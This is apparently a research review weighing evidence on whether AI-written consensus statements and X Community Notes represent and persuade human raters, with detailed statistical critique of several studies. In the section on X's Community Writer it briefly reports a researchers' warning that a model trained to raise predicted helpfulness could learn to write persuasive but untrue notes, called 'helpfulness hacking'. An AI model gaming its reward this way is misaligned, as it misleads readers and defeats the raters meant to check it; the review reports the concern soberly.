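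The toughest human baseline comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders across four preregistered experiments. The researchers chose the human persuaders for the first experiment through a separate tournament. They didn't tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and they disabled copying and pasting so that the experts couldn't use AI-generated text.

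These precautions would also improve a test of mediators. The ban on pasting is especially useful now, because statements that paid mediators copy from a chatbot can't serve as a human baseline. However, the experts also had to compose every message during the conversation and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. That is fair for a live debate, but a mediator writing a joint statement would normally have time to think and revise.

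The result makes it plausible that a current AI system could also beat professional mediators. Today's models write far better than the one in the Habermas Machine. But persuasion differs from mediation, because a persuader succeeds by moving one person toward a position chosen in advance, while a mediator has to find wording that several people with different positions will accept. A system could be excellent at persuasion and still write a statement that one person in a group of five rejects.

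Comparing the machine with professional mediators would be expensive. If its lead over them were as large as in the 2023 experiment and the ratings varied as much, a study would need about 70 mediators with four rounds each to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. If the lead were half as large, the study would need about 270. Having ten professionals serve many groups each would be cheaper, but the results would depend heavily on which ten took part.

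## Do people who took no part in the process feel represented?

A government that wants to describe public opinion needs statements that also fit people who never joined a discussion. Fish and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether AI-generated statements can do this in August 2024. They collected opinions on abortion from 100 US residents, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into five statements, and asked 100 other residents how well those statements captured their views. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the scores are dated, but few later studies have used such a clean design.

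### Five statements instead of one

The method produces a slate, a short list of five statements that should represent people in proportion to their numbers, rather than a single consensus. If 60% of the public hold one position, about three of the statements should express it. A statement can succeed even if everyone outside the group it represents dislikes it.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. Fish and colleagues call their standard "balanced justified representation." A slate fails it if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, say 5, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be anything someone could write on the topic, even if no one has.

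To meet this standard, the system builds the slate in rounds. In each round, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people not yet assigned a statement, is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 of those people who like it most, and repeats the process with the rest.

Suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement 5 or higher, and consider the round in which the first of them gets an assignment. All 20 were still waiting when that round began, so the system could have picked the missing statement. The statement it picked instead must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. This means the first of the 20 to leave got a statement they rate 5 or higher, so the group no longer meets the condition for a failure.

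The standard is weaker than it may sound, since a group has no valid complaint if even one member is satisfied. Groups of fewer than 20 have no claim. In the first sample, about eight people most favored allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterward, but no statement on the final slate took that position.

The proof also assumes that the system knows everyone's ratings and can search every possible statement. In practice, the approval predictor supplied the ratings. The system grouped people with similar opinions and prompted GPT-4o to write a statement that each group's least satisfied member would accept. Five rounds of this produced at most 35 new candidates.

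### How good were the predictions?

The first 100 people answered four open questions, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements. The scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), with "well" as the midpoint. GPT-4o's predictions of these ratings were off by 0.93 points on average and put 86.7% of pairs in the right order.

The predictor did about as well on pairs of ratings from the same person (87.4%) as on pairs of ratings of the same statement (83.3%). The system needs both abilities because it has to predict which statement a person would prefer and who would like a statement most. Most mistakes were on pairs of ratings only one step apart.

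These tests used the example statements, not the ones the system later chose. The first 100 people never rated the final slate, and Fish and colleagues report no predictions for the second 100. The fresh survey can show whether the slate suits new people, but not how much the predictor overestimated approval of the chosen statements.

### What the second sample thought

The researchers recruited 110 people for each survey through Prolific and removed submissions that looked careless or AI-written, including one that contained a notice about reaching the free limit for GPT-4o. A team member who couldn't see the answers then chose 100 people to match the US population on gender and 2020 presidential vote, but both samples were younger than that population.

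Three of the five statements were pro-choice and very similar to each other. The fourth was that abortion should be illegal in most cases. The fifth was that abortion should not be used as a form of birth control but should be allowed if the mother's life is in danger, or early in a pregnancy after rape or incest.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 people's survey answers in one prompt and asked for five different beliefs. The second sample rated all ten statements in random order. The researchers then assigned each rater to one statement per slate, with 20 raters for each statement:

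| | Full method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned statement captures my view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Top two answers combined | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint (20 needed for a failure) | 5 | 9 |

The last row uses the other slate's statements as alternatives. For example, nine people rated one of the full method's pro-choice statements "exceptionally" but did not give that rating to their statement from the single prompt. Neither slate failed this check, but it covers only five of the possible alternatives.

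The headline figure of 84 counts only each person's rating of one assigned statement. Across all ten statements, the mean rating was 2.74 and the median was "moderately." The 20 people assigned to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three pro-choice ones. Participants rated how well a statement captured their viewpoint, not whether they could accept it as a policy. The ratings are evidence that the slate covered the main positions, but they don't measure common ground between them.

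### Matching people to a statement raises the score

The second sample had no influence on the slate, but it did influence the matching. Fish and colleagues used these raters' own answers to find the assignment with the highest possible mean, subject to the rule of 20 per statement. Here is how that works with four invented raters and two statements:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Free choice | Equal blocs |
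|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The eight ratings average 3.5. If everyone takes the statement they like better, the mean is 5.5. Equal blocs allow only two people per statement, so one person has to switch to B. Person 3 loses least by switching, and the mean drops to 5.0. That is still 1.5 points above the average of all eight ratings, although nobody has changed their mind.

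Counting the better rating is reasonable if the goal is a list on which everyone can find their own view. But even a meaningless list would get a high score this way. Suppose raters pick numbers from 0 to 6 at random, independently for each statement, and we keep each person's highest:

| Statements rated independently | Mean of the highest rating | Share with a 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 29% |
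| 3 | 4.7 | 64% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 81% |

Five random answers per person give almost the same result as the real study. With 100 people, requiring equal blocs would hardly lower the result, because many people have tied favorites.

The real ratings clearly weren't random. People rated the three pro-choice statements alike, so the slate offered closer to three separate chances than five, and 84% is well above the 64% that random ratings would give with three. The real raters also disagreed along recognizable lines. Still, the random result shows why a matched score of 84% should be compared with the score of another slate matched in the same way, and not with the approval share for a single statement, such as those in the discussion-group studies.

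Matching also picks up chance variation in how people answer. If someone's ratings of three equivalent texts vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of the three ratings will average 0.42 points above that person's real opinion. The top of the scale limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

A stricter test would assign people to statements without using the ratings that determine the score. The predictor could use a new person's written opinion to assign them a statement, which they would then rate. Alternatively, people could rate every statement twice, with the first ratings used for matching and the second for scoring. Either version would also be closer to how an organizer might use the system, because it would test whether the system can identify whom each statement represents.

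### Was the full method better than one prompt?

The single prompt had the same help from matching, so its 78 is a better benchmark than zero or the average rating. The full method beats it by six people out of 100.

That difference is too small to be convincing. Because the same people rated both slates, the comparison depends on the raters who gave a top-two answer to their statement from one slate but not the other. If six such raters favored the full method and none favored the single prompt, an exact test would give *p* = 0.03. With seven against one, *p* would be 0.07. The mean ratings differ by 0.16 points, and the slight advantage at every level of the scale is encouraging. But each method produced only one slate on one topic, and GPT-4o gives different text each time, so another run could have narrowed or reversed the lead.

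The equal blocs may also have favored the full method. That method is designed to produce a proportional slate, while the simple prompt asked for "five different beliefs" without mentioning proportions. Two of GPT-4o's statements were broadly pro-choice, one set a time limit, one allowed narrow exceptions, and one called for a total ban. Roughly 60% of the first sample were pro-choice, and the second sample had the same political makeup by design. Two statements could cover only 40 people, so about 20 pro-choice raters probably had to take a statement that wasn't broadly pro-choice. One extra sentence asking GPT-4o for a proportional slate might have closed much of the gap.

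Near-duplicates also help a slate by giving raters more similar statements to choose from. Pro-choice raters had three on one slate and two on the other. With the half-point variation above, the third statement adds about 0.14 points for each of these raters, close to the observed lead of 0.16 across the whole sample.

The second sample also didn't rate a slate written without survey answers, although GPT-4o had already produced one, the five example statements in the first survey. Americans' positions on abortion are well known, and a language model can list them without a survey. If such a list had scored 75, the 100 opinions would have contributed very little. On a local dispute the model knows nothing about, survey answers might contribute much more.

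The study gives good evidence that five machine-written statements can cover the views of most people in a fresh sample, but only weak evidence that the elaborate procedure is needed. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose holding a vote rather than relying on the predictor. Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements by other participants, and organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group of 20 with a shared complaint.

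### What did the follow-up test on people?

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. A group with a quarter of the people gets a quarter of the words, which it can use for one long statement or several short ones.

The researchers also worked out how prediction errors weaken the guarantee. If every prediction is within β points of the truth, a group can miss out by up to 2β points even if the statement writer is perfect, because one error can make the assigned statement look better than it is and another can make the alternative look worse. They proved that no procedure using such predictions can guarantee a smaller loss. If predictions may be off by one point, the loss could be two points, the distance from "excellently" to "well" on the abortion survey's scale. The earlier predictor's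 errors averaged nearly a point, and some were larger, so a guarantee based on its predictions is too loose to replace a survey.

But the new system, PROSE, had no such survey. The researchers ran it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the reviewers to rate the results, so a second GPT-4o predictor, with a different prompt that made it reason step by step, scored the slates from 1 to 6. PROSE's predicted scores averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 and were higher than those of all four alternatives on every dataset.

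One of the alternatives was a slate that GPT-4o wrote given only the topic and the word limit, a comparison missing from the abortion study. On the reviews of a weight-loss drug, this slate scored 3.15 and PROSE scored 3.39 (*p* = 0.053). PROSE's lead was larger on the other three datasets, at 0.8 and 1.1 points on the two sets of birth-control reviews and 1.0 on Bowling Green. The lead was slightly larger on one of the birth-control sets than on Bowling Green, even though Bowling Green is the most local subject and so probably the one the model has the least information about. Four datasets are too few to settle whether people's opinions matter most where the model has the least information.

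The only human judgments in the follow-up were votes that Polis users in Bowling Green had already cast on other people's comments. Nobody there voted on a PROSE statement. The researchers took 51 users who had each cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes. For 84% of them, each predictor gave higher average scores to the comments they had upvoted than to those they had downvoted. This shows that GPT-4o could usually tell comments a person liked from comments they disliked. The abortion study also reported 84%, but for a different measure.

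Boehmer and colleagues argue that their two predictors are fairly independent, since the sizes of their score gaps barely correlate across users (0.13). But each predictor got the order wrong for eight users, and four of those users were the same. If the errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about one user.

The follow-up gives a hint about the effect of matching. PROSE kept the assignments made by its own predictor, and the second predictor scored them, much like the stricter test described above. Reassigning people according to the second predictor's scores would have raised the average by about 15%, or roughly half a point. If human ratings behaved similarly, the abortion study's mean of 5.31 would be noticeably lower without the matching. The two studies use different scales and kinds of raters, so the 15% figure can't be used to correct that mean.

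### Other tests with a second sample

Few studies so far have shown machine-written statements to people who took no part in the process, and those differ from the abortion study in ways that make their results hard to combine.

The largest study is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which used 7,500 participants from a representative US sample. After an initial group had supplied opinions, another 4,500 people, 450 for each question, wrote their own opinion and rated a summary of the earlier ones. They judged how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they approved of it as a policy. They could not choose the best of five, so the matching problem doesn't arise. The study also asked about representation and approval separately, which avoids treating a good description of someone's view as a proposal they would support. However,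 the texts were summaries of a debate, and a summary can represent all sides accurately without including anything they agree on.

*Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, comes closer to consensus search. A language model rewrote policy proposals to increase agreement and reduce differences between groups, using simulated people based on survey data to screen the versions. In a separate survey wave, 58.1% of respondents agreed with one rewritten proposition. No one rated the original wording at the same time, so the figure can't show whether rewriting helped, and the thesis cautions against reading it that way.

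Some much larger projects held real votes but had no second sample. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes conversations among more than 2,500 Americans, which Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, organized with the Napolitan Institute. Participants voted on propositions that AI had generated from what they said. According to an organizer's account in Townhall, a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two-thirds of congressional districts to enter a "Declaration of American Ideals." With 435 districts, each had about six participants on average. The vote does test the AI's wording, but all the voters had taken part in the conversation. The reported approval is also somewhat higher than a new vote would show, because the statements were selected for having passed.

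*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, likewise says that any compromise a model generates would need a final vote by human participants. That vote would show whether the peacebuilders accept the compromise, but not whether other Israelis and Palestinians do, since people who volunteer for peacebuilding are unlikely to be typical of either public.

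Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) return to the search for one statement in a newer theoretical paper, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, and give each group the power to veto bad options in proportion to its size. They prove how many queries about people's preferences the search requires, then test their method on synthetic preferences. Testing with fresh raters could show whether real people on each side would accept a statement that survives these vetoes.

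## Do fact-checking notes chosen for broad appeal win over real raters?

Community Notes on X is a good place to test consensus search because large numbers of people with opposing politics rate the same short notes every day. De and colleagues chose notes by predicted approval, and participants in a 2024 survey preferred them to the best existing notes 75.2% of the time. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested AI-written notes on X itself and found a much smaller lead, but their system didn't choose notes by predicted approval.

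### How the system chooses a note

De and colleagues call their notes Supernotes. The system starts with a post for which X users have proposed at least three notes, none of which has enough support for X to show it. It then takes four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, writes 100 candidates. Each time, it receives the post and a different selection of the existing notes, along with their ratings and the reasons that raters ticked.
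2. For each candidate, the system draws a random jury from everyone who has rated notes on X. The approval predictor estimates how likely each juror is to answer "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful."
3. The system turns these probabilities into ratings and uses the Community Notes formula to calculate a helpfulness score.
4. It drops candidates that sound biased or speculative, add new links, contain broken ones or run over 280 characters, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest score.

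In the third step, the system draws each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. Suppose every juror has a 60% chance of answering "helpful." If the system always took the most likely answer, the jury would be unanimous, although about 40% of real raters would answer differently. On existing notes, drawing the ratings at random cut the average error of the predicted score from 0.16 to 0.09.

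The predictor's AUC was 0.85, which means that, given one rating that was "helpful" and one that wasn't, it gives the first a higher chance of being "helpful" about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The system picked the best note on a new post 70% of the time. Its success rate was 76% with two notes to choose from, 73% with three and 49% with four or more, where guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time. The search itself is harder, because the system has to choose among 100 candidates written by one language model, and these probably resemble each other more than notes by different people do.

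### What participants preferred

The survey had 42 held-out raters in the US, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, recruited through a site for paid studies. Each judged the notes on 12 posts from a set of 100. For each post, they saw the Supernote and the best existing note in random order, without knowing which was which, then rated both and picked the more helpful one.

The Supernotes' win rate was 75.2%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 79%. If "not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1, the Supernotes averaged 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58. Participants also rated the Supernotes higher for clarity, neutral language and coverage of the post's claims, but the largest differences were in context and sources.

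Those two differences suggest that Supernotes lead because they can combine facts from several notes. For example, one post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt if reelected. One user's note explained that he lacked the authority, and another described a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote included both facts and both links, while each existing note had only some of them.

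### Which posts and which rivals?

The experiment included only posts on which the predictor favored the Supernote and gave it a score above 0.40. De and colleagues don't say how many posts this rule excluded. If it excluded half, and participants would have split evenly on those, the win rate across all posts would be about 63%.

X could apply the same rule and publish a Supernote only when the prediction is favorable. So the selection is reasonable for testing a product, but the 75.2% doesn't estimate how often the method improves on existing notes in general.

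The competing note also had not yet gained enough support for X to show it. The researchers looked at each post one hour after its third note appeared, dropped any post that already had a note with enough support, and used the note with the highest score at that point. This is a realistic starting point, since X never shows a note on 91% of posts with proposed notes. But it means the survey didn't compare Supernotes with the best notes people write.

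The choice of rival relied on early ratings, so the rival may not always have been the best note. It was also a single note rather than a synthesis of several. A synthesis written by a person with the same three notes and instructions as GPT-4o-mini would have been a stronger human baseline.

### Would X have shown the Supernotes?

The Supernotes' measured scores averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes. On average, the Supernotes scored at least 0.08 lower than predicted.

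The winner's curse probably explains some of the shortfall, since the predicted scores were off by 0.09 on average even for existing notes.

The number of ratings may account for the rest. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty in the Community Notes formula stays the same however many people rate a note, while each additional rating adds evidence that can outweigh it. A note with about five ratings, like each Supernote, therefore scores lower than one with 50 equally good ratings.

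Li and Bakker's data from X suggest how much this can matter. They rescored some notes using a subset of the ratings, about eight per note. Human-written notes averaged 0.18, compared with 0.24 in the full data, and 1.9% qualified for display, compared with 18.0%. The change in raters and posts may explain some of the drop. With the settings Twitter published in 2022, the penalty alone would lower a score only slightly once both sides had rated a note. Even so, a threshold designed for notes with dozens of ratings is clearly a poor test for notes with five.

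The survey ratings also suggest that the calculation kept the Supernotes' scores down. Their average rating was 0.18 higher than that of the existing notes, but their average score was only 0.08 higher. If the scores had also differed by 0.18, the Supernotes would have averaged 0.42, just above the threshold. The existing notes were less affected because their scores also used public ratings from X.

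Small samples can also be one-sided by chance. If each note has five raters, and each rater is equally likely to lean left or right, about six in every 100 notes will have raters from only one side. Those notes score near zero no matter how good their ratings are.

De and colleagues could use their existing data to estimate the effect of having so few ratings. Participants also rated the existing notes, so the researchers could score those notes from the survey ratings alone and compare the results with the notes' scores on X. Any drop would show how much of the Supernotes' shortfall could be due to the small paid sample rather than the predictor.

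### How much did the predictor add?

A second experiment compared the Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same language model. Twenty new participants each judged 20 of 40 posts, which gave ten choices per post. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (95% interval 57% to 66%). This is close to the 59.4% that Bakker and colleagues estimated for selection in their 2022 system, though the two systems use different models and tasks.

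Selection could help by choosing which existing notes to combine or how to word the result. The Supernote won 62.4% of the time when the two texts drew on different notes and 59.1% when they drew on the same ones. Wording therefore seems to matter, but the interval for the 59.1% figure runs from 50% to 68%, so the evidence is weak.

If leads are normally distributed, the Supernotes' 75.2% win rate against the best existing notes corresponds to a lead of 0.68 standard deviations, and their 61.5% win rate against random candidates corresponds to 0.29. Selection would then account for about two-fifths of the Supernotes' lead over existing notes, and a random candidate would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time. These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different participants and only some of the same posts.

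The ablation may also overstate the predictor's effect. De and colleagues describe the rival note as a random output of the writing step, which comes before the checks for bias, links and length. The link check alone rejected about 8% of candidates. If a tenth of the random candidates had a fault that made them lose every time, the Supernote's win rate against the others would be about 57%. Comparing the Supernote with a random candidate that had passed every check would isolate the predictor's effect.

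Participants in this experiment only chose between two notes, and the paper doesn't report their choices by political side. The ablation therefore shows that selection produced notes people liked better, but not that the gain came from wording both sides accept, which the simulated, politically mixed jury was meant to find.

### An AI writer on X

X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes since September 2025, though human contributors' ratings still determine which notes appear. Li and Bakker ran an AI writer there from November 2025 through January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors rated the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 times.

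For each post that users had flagged, the model Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It wrote no note for 29% of posts because they didn't seem misleading, and none for 7% because there wasn't enough evidence. For each remaining post it wrote one note, which went through checks of its links, length and quality.

The system never wrote several notes and chose among them, so it wasn't a consensus search. The closest step was its quality check, which used an X model called ClaimOpinion. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), this model predicts whether people will find a note helpful by checking whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Such a filter can block a weak note but can't pick the best of several. The system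 was, however, instructed to write a note that people with different viewpoints would approve of. Li and Bakker's results are therefore evidence about AI authorship with instructions to seek broad appeal, and provide little evidence about the value of predicting approval.

### Which raters liked the AI notes more?

Li and Bakker divided the raters into three groups by viewpoint factor, with negative numbers on the left. These are the average shares of "helpful" ratings per note:

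| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better than the human notes in every group, and the lowest group score rose from 67.5% to 73.1%. But the gap between left and right also grew, from almost nothing for the human notes to about six points for the AI notes, which were more popular on the left.

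The main analysis was a mixed-effects model that used each rater's exact viewpoint factor, *f*, and allowed for differences between individual notes and raters. It scored ratings as 0, 0.5 or 1. The published coefficients give the AI notes' lead as

$$0.104-0.087f-0.190f^2$$

For a rater in the center, where *f* is 0, the lead is 0.104, or about a tenth of the scale. The last two terms reduce it toward the extremes, and faster on the right:

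| Viewpoint factor | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the AI notes | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.07 |

The lead disappears at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. Beyond those points, the model predicts that people prefer the human notes. The exact points are uncertain because the model fits a smooth curve to the lead, and the curve's shape depends mainly on where most of the raters are. A simpler version with three groups gives leads of 0.095 on the left, 0.098 in the middle and 0.012 on the right. Both versions suggest that Li and Bakker's description of the AI notes as more popular "across the political spectrum" holds for broad groups but not for strongly right-leaning raters.

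Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58% against 51%) and criticized them less often as argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). They also marked the AI notes as unnecessary more often (37% against 26%). Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the system took a joke or an opinion literally.

The AI notes were longer, at 36 words against 27, and cited more links. When the researchers corrected for length, links, readability and tone, the AI notes' lead in the center fell from 0.104 to 0.088, so these features explain only a small part of it.

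### When the same people judge both notes

People on X choose which notes to rate, so the raters of an AI note may differ from those of a human note in ways the model doesn't capture. Li and Bakker therefore also looked at how the same people rated competing notes.

One analysis used only raters who had judged every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. Helpfulness scores recalculated from these ratings averaged 0.21 for the AI notes and 0.18 for the human notes. The AI notes' lead was 0.019 after allowing for differences between posts, which was statistically significant but small next to the threshold of 0.40.

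Another analysis counted how often a person rated one of two competing notes higher:

| Same rater, same post | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rated both notes the same | 71.0% |
| Rated the AI note higher | 15.8% |
| Rated the human note higher | 13.2% |

Excluding ties, the AI notes won 54.4% of comparisons. Including ties, they won only 2.6 percentage points more often than they lost. If both sides won by the same margin on average, the AI notes' lead was at most 0.026 on the scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the lead in the main analysis.

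When the main analysis was limited to posts with both kinds of note, the lead was still 0.096, so the choice of posts doesn't explain the difference. The analyses also weight notes differently, and a popular post with hundreds of raters has a large influence on the count of comparisons. People who rate both notes may also be judging something else, such as whether the post needs a note at all, and then give both the same rating. The direct comparison controls better for who is rating, but it covers only people who chose to rate both notes.

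Scores on the platform are even less favorable to the AI notes. Li and Bakker compared the scores of AI and human notes on the same post, giving every post equal weight, and found that the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time. The 95% interval is 42.8% to 50.1%, so the two kinds of note may well have been equally successful.

### Why did X show fewer of the AI notes?

X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap mainly to timing. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts where both wrote notes, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and notes with few ratings face the penalty described above.

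If that explanation is right, the gap should shrink among notes with similar exposure, and it did:

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The rows with a minimum number of ratings could be skewed, because good notes may attract more ratings. Comparing notes written within an hour of each other avoids this problem, but only 190 AI notes and 215 human notes qualified. The margin of error on the difference is about eight points, so a moderate gap in either direction remains possible.

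The timing explanation for the AI notes' deficit is convincing, but removing the deficit doesn't reveal a clear lead. In every row with similar exposure, X showed AI and human notes at nearly the same rate. The AI notes' clearest advantage was fewer rejections by raters. Only 1.1% received a "not helpful" verdict, against 4.1% of the human notes.

### Why the survey and the platform disagree

A win rate of 75.2% in the survey and 54.4% on X might suggest that surveys exaggerate. The two tests differ in too many ways to support that conclusion:

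| | Supernotes survey | Live test on X |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the AI | Existing notes, with ratings and reasons | The post, replies and search results |
| Choice by predicted approval | Yes, from 100 candidates | No |
| Human rival | Best note not yet shown | Any human note on the post |
| Raters | 42 paid participants | 42,521 contributors |
| Notes each person rates | Assigned by the researchers | Chosen by the rater |
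| AI notes labeled | No | Yes |
| Ratings per note | About five | Median of 22 for AI notes |
| Ties | Participants had to choose | 71% |

The survey also didn't test whether AI writers can tell if a post needs a note, a decision they often get wrong. Participants compared two notes on each post, and every post had already attracted at least three, so several people had decided that it needed one. On X, an AI writer has to recognize which posts are jokes or opinions, and "not needed" was a common complaint.

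Paid participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Hiding who wrote the notes reduces this risk and prevents dislike of AI from affecting the ratings. On the platform, contributors see that a note is AI-written, and some may rate it lower for that reason. A survey can also have the same people judge both notes with equal exposure, which the platform test could only approximate afterward.

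To find out how much the setting matters, researchers would need to test the same notes in both settings. They could show paid participants unlabeled pairs of notes that contributors have already rated on X, then compare the two sets of ratings. Showing the AI label to half the participants would separate its effect from that of other differences between the settings.

### Do AI writers in general do better?

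*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, seems to contradict Li and Bakker. From September 2025 through March 2026, the 24 AI accounts it covers wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

The comparison includes all human notes. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people also write notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency spam. In Li and Bakker's data, X showed 18.0% of the human notes on posts that their AI writer covered, twice the rate for human notes in general. The choice of posts could therefore explain the whole difference that the R Street Institute found, although the two studies cover slightly different months.

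The institute also looked only at notes with a final verdict, of which 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were "helpful." It estimated that X would show another 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings if more people rated them. This assumes that these notes are as good as those with a verdict. But most notes never get a verdict, even with many ratings. In Li and Bakker's study, X showed 29.4% of the AI notes with at least 50 ratings and rejected fewer than 1%, which left about 70% undecided. The institute tried to exclude notes whose support was one-sided, but its projection still looks far too optimistic.

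AI notes have also become common for reasons largely unrelated to their win rate. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A writer that submits thousands of notes can account for a large share of visible notes even if people like each one no better than a human-written note.

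### A live system that predicts helpfulness

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, comes closer to consensus search. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed a more ambitious system that would predict how different types of people would rate a note, combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and train the note-writing model to raise that score. They warned that such a model might learn to write persuasive but untrue notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking."

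The Community Writer uses a simpler method. Each of two language models writes up to three notes on a post, and ClaimOpinion picks the best note from each model. Other models then reject notes that they predict will fail. One is a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data to predict whether a note will be displayed. Unlike the Supernotes predictor, none of these models predicts how each person will rate a note. But they learn from outcomes that depend on support from different viewpoints, so they select for broad appeal indirectly.

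Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report results for four weeks in June 2026. The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes therefore did better than average, but several parts of the system could be responsible. Before writing, a model picks posts that seem likely to get a successful note. After publication, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting these notes early reduces the number of ratings used but doesn't improve any note.

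The predictions still leave a lot of uncertainty. In its four main streams of posts, the system submitted notes for about a fifth of the posts it had drafted notes for. X then showed a note on about 9% of those posts. Many of the others probably had too few ratings for a verdict, so the lack of one doesn't mean raters disliked the note.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writing techniques is limited. To measure how much prediction itself helps, they could submit a small random sample of the notes the system rejects and see how contributors rate them. They could also submit a randomly chosen draft on some posts and the draft ClaimOpinion ranks highest on others. Either test would have thousands of real raters from both sides, far more than the 20 participants in the Supernotes ablation.

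### Does human feedback improve AI notes?

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. Because real ratings guide the revisions, the system depends less on predicted approval. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts up to early May.

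The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Gains were larger when suggestions challenged a factual claim and smaller when they came from people with extreme viewpoint factors.

Feedback may explain only part of the improvement, because the system is more likely to replace notes when their scores are low. Suppose a draft's true score is 0.20 but its first few raters happen to give it 0.10. The system is then more likely to replace it, and a new version that is no better will probably score closer to 0.20, an effect called regression to the mean. De, Slaughter and colleagues found that low-scoring versions improved most, which they attribute to their having more room to improve, but luck would produce the same pattern. Having new raters compare the first and last versions side by side would separate the two explanations.

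Even after revision, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Counting each post once instead of each version would raise the 1.8% to about 3% at most.

A shortage of ratings is a likely cause. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision had to win support mostly from new people. The posts also differed, in that nobody had proposed an ordinary note on 76.5% of them, which may mean that few people saw those posts or thought they needed a note.

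## Who are the raters, and whom do they stand for?

The people who rate notes on X are volunteers. Most of the other raters in these studies took part for pay, and a lottery picked another 200. A statement that wins among paid British crowdworkers could do better or worse with the British public, so a result applies only to people like those who gave the ratings.

### Five ways to find raters

| Pool | Where researchers used it | Whom the result speaks for | Bias to expect |
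|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers from one country | The 2022 system and most Habermas Machine experiments | UK residents who do paid online studies | More used to studies, and perhaps more alike, than the public |
| Quota samples | The abortion study and the Supernotes survey | Users of a survey site, in fixed proportions | Balance only on traits that have a quota |
| Stratified samples of a platform's users | The Birdwatch surveys | Twitter users who answer surveys | Too few users who ignore surveys |
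| Platform volunteers | Community Notes | Active contributors | Keen raters who choose what to rate |
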